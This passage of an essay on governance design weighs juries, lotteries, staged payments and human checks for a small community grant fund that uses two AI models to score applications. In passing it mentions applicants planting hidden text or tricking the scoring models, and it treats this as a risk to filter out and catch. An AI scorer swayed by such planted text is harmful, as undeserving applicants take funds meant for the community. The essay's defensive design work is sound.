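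Other disputes arose because the question was vague. Traders had put more than $200 million into a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and people disagreed about whether that was a suit. The vote was "no", and many traders blamed a few powerful holders, though UMA's co-founder denied this. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a similar dispute over whether Polymarket's American site counted as live after a quiet launch to a few testers. A grant criterion such as "active in the community" will cause similar disputes unless the fund defines it before the round.

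Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could decide disputed markets in place of UMA's voters. Using information from before the vote, the best of five models matched UMA's ruling in 89.6% of 259 disputed markets. Traders thought some of those rulings were wrong, so a match doesn't prove that the model was right. The models were much worse at predicting from the rules alone which markets people would dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A fund therefore can't rely on a model to pick out the awards that members will object to, and has to give members a way to object.

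### Experts, elected reviewers or members drawn by lot

Experts are well suited to settling disputes about facts. A programmer can tell whether a security tool works, while five randomly chosen members probably can't. But in a small field, the experts know the applicants and sometimes compete with them. Computer science conferences limit this problem by assigning reviewers to papers partly at random (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*). A dishonest author then can't be sure of getting a friendly reviewer.

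Members can vote out elected reviewers, which gives them some control over how the reviewers set priorities. But applicants know months ahead which reviewers to befriend. In a DAO dominated by a few delegates, those delegates would also choose the reviewers.

If the fund draws jurors by lot for each dispute, applicants don't know in advance whom to lobby. Jurors also resemble the membership more closely than a committee of volunteers does, so they are the best choice for questions such as whether a choir serves the fund's purpose as well as a software tool does. Somebody has to explain the technical points to the jurors, and that person will have some influence over them.

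Applicants can judge one another, a method called distributed peer review that UKRI plans to use more widely. According to Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*, one trial saved a lot of time, but about two thirds of people surveyed strongly doubted that the method would produce suitable reviewers. In a round with only ten grants, every applicant also gains by marking down the others.

Kleros, another blockchain service, has the longest record with randomly drawn juries. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that it had settled more than 1,500 disputes since 2019, a few of them about Gitcoin grants. Would-be jurors deposit Kleros's token, and the more they deposit, the more likely they are to be drawn. Jurors commit to a hidden vote and reveal it later. Those who voted with the largest group receive fees and the other jurors' deposits.

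Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with each other rather than paying them a flat fee. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) explains that anonymous jurors who don't care about the outcome could collect a flat fee and vote at random without reading the evidence. The designers hope that each juror will expect the others to vote for the truth, and so do the same. According to *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020), this was still a conjecture because nobody had measured how often Kleros juries reached the wrong verdict.

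The payment rule would work poorly for disputes about an AI's decision. A juror who wants to match strangers has to pick an answer the strangers are also likely to think of, and the AI's score is the most obvious one in the file. Members of a community usually care where its money goes, so the fund can pay them a flat fee and ask for written reasons.

Kleros's rule on appeals is more useful. Each appeal goes to a new jury of twice the size plus one, so a jury of five becomes eleven. Suppose some members allied with an applicant will vote for it whatever the evidence, and everyone else votes correctly. The table shows how often the allies would form a majority of the jury.

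| Share of members allied with the applicant | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |

Larger juries protect well against a small clique but very little against a large faction. The table's figures also depend on each member having only one ticket in the draw. Someone who joins under twenty names gets twenty tickets, so the fund has to verify identities before it can draw a fair jury.

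### Holding the money back

The fund needs a delay between announcing the winners and paying them, because a successful challenge achieves little once the money has gone. Two weeks would give volunteers time to read the applications. UMA's shortest challenge period, two hours, would favor whoever happened to be online. A delay is hard on applicants who have rent to pay, so the fund should announce it in advance and, after that, hold up only the grants that somebody has challenged.

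Paying in stages reduces the gain from cheating. If the fund pays $2,500 at first and $7,500 after three months if there is evidence of progress, an applicant who plans to do no work can expect only the first payment. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter that applicant falls from $40,000 to $10,000. Groups without savings may need a larger first payment to get started.

Caps on payments limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Ordinary code can block payments above $10,000 to one applicant or $100,000 in one round, whatever the model writes. The fund can also let any two of three elected members veto a payment they find suspicious. The veto should only send the grant to a jury, and it should lapse if the jury doesn't meet within a month. The members could still delay a grant, but they couldn't redirect the money to their friends or block a project permanently.

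### Drawing lots among sound applications

A fund can also reduce the advantage of a high score. Several research funders now reject the weak proposals and draw lots among some or all of the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have followed. The Swiss foundation estimates a range for each proposal's rank and draws lots only among those whose range includes the cut-off for funding (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*).

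Lotteries don't find better projects. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a funder knows exactly how review scores relate to quality, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as a lottery. Real funders don't know that relationship exactly, and they have other reasons to use lotteries. A lottery stops panels from arguing over proposals that are almost equally good, and gives applicants less to gain from polishing theirs.

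Suppose twenty of the fifty applications are sound and the fund picks its ten winners from them at random. Reaching the pass mark is then worth $5,000, a 50% chance of a $10,000 grant, and further points add nothing. If each extra point costs $200, as in the earlier polishing example, an applicant will buy at most 25 points instead of 50.

The pass mark itself remains worth fighting for. Goldberg and colleagues examined the lottery designs that funders use now, with review data from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation. They found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3, which would be worth $3,000 in the example fund. They propose a smoother rule:

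chance = w × score + b, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses w, which sets how much each point matters, and a program finds the b that makes the applicants' chances add up to the number of grants. With two grants and four applicants, the chances might be 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

Making the chance of funding rise gradually with the score doesn't by itself stop applicants from polishing their applications. If the chance rises from 0 to 100% between scores of 60 and 80, each extra point adds 5 percentage points, which is worth $500 but costs $200 in polishing. Polishing stops paying when a point adds less than 2 percentage points, so the lottery has to stretch over at least fifty points of a 100-point scale, and many weak projects will win money. For a small fund, a lottery with equal odds for every application above a pass mark is easier to explain, but people need to read the applications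 close to the mark.

According to Wonkhe, there is no very strong evidence that lotteries make a large difference. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications to one scheme rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 after the Academy introduced a lottery. The lottery may have attracted some of the extra applicants, though applications have also risen at many funders without one. Experts still have to assess every applicant, and about 60% pass the quality check.

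A lottery also increases the reward for applying under several names. Each extra sound application is another ticket worth almost $5,000, so a fund that can't verify identities shouldn't use a lottery.

### A procedure for the fund with fifty applications

These parts can be combined as follows. The numbers of doubtful cases, appeals and challenges are guesses.

1. The fund publishes its criteria, pass mark and payment schedule. Applicants prove who they are, and each may apply once.
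2. A program removes hidden text, and two models from different developers score every application separately. They agree that 14 are sound and 24 are not. The other 12 are close to the pass mark or divide the models.
3. Two people read each of the 12 before seeing any scores. Another person reads six of the 24 rejections, chosen at random. If any of the six should have passed, people read the other 18 as well.
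4. Rejected applicants receive reasons and have a week to appeal free of charge. Two new readers decide each appeal.
5. The fund draws ten winners from about twenty sound applications, using a public source of random numbers that it named in advance. It draws a replacement only when a place falls vacant.
6. A reviewer spends an hour on each winner, reading the text that the models received and telephoning people who use the project.
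7. The fund publishes the winning applications. For two weeks, anyone can challenge one with a $200 deposit. Five members drawn by lot hear each challenge, and the losing side can appeal once to a new jury of eleven.
8. Winners receive $2,500 after the two weeks, and $7,500 three months later if they show progress.

The appeals come before the draw so that a reinstated applicant gets the same chance as everyone else.

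| Task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful applications | 12, with two readers each | 8 |
| Sample of rejections | 6, with one reader each | 2 |
| Appeals by applicants | 6, with two readers each | 4 |
| Checks on winners | 10 winners and 2 replacements, an hour each | 12 |
| Challenges | 2, with five jurors for an hour each | 10 |
| Progress checks | 10, half an hour each | 5 |
| Total | | 41 |

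If all three members of a committee read every application, they would need fifty hours in total, not counting phone calls or disputes. The AI accounts for little of the difference, because it affects only the first three rows, which add up to 14 hours, and one person could read all fifty applications in 17. A fund of this size would do better to have a person read every application and use the models as second readers. But with 5,000 applications for the same ten grants, and similar proportions of doubtful cases and appeals, the total in the table would rise to about 1,250 hours, a quarter of what three readers for each application would need.

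The procedure greatly reduces the reward for cheating. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of fraudulent applications at the winner check and, independently, 80% of the remaining ones at the progress check. A hopeless project that tricks both models has a 50% chance in the draw and a 20% chance of surviving the first check. It then collects $2,500 and has a 20% chance of another $7,500. Its expected gain is

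0.5 × 0.2 × ($2,500 + 0.2 × $7,500) = $400

In the fund with no human review, the same trick was worth $10,000.

### Where the procedure could fail

The $400 figure depends heavily on reviewers being alert. If they are tired and recognise only 40% of frauds at each check, the expected gain rises to $2,100. The fund can plant errors to test whether reviewers are still alert, and it can limit each person to a few applications at a sitting. Finding enough people may be harder. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, most of deep funding's recent jury data came from personal messages and from sessions in which an organiser met or called a juror. The example fund would need about four hours from each of ten paid reviewers and jurors.

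Frivolous challenges could use up those hours quickly. A rival with $2,000 could challenge all ten winners, which would take fifty hours of jurors' time and delay every payment. The fund can allow each member one open challenge at a time and have a reviewer dismiss any that lack evidence. Ten friends could still get around the limit by filing one challenge each, and somebody else has to oversee the reviewer's dismissals.

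Juries are most at risk in close communities, which are the kind likely to run such a fund. If the choir's singers and their families make up 40% of the members, they will hold a majority on almost a third of five-person juries, and appealing to an eleven-person jury barely helps. The fund can exclude members with declared ties to either side, but many ties go undeclared. For the largest local groups, it may have to borrow jurors from another community, who will know less about the choir but have no reason to protect it.
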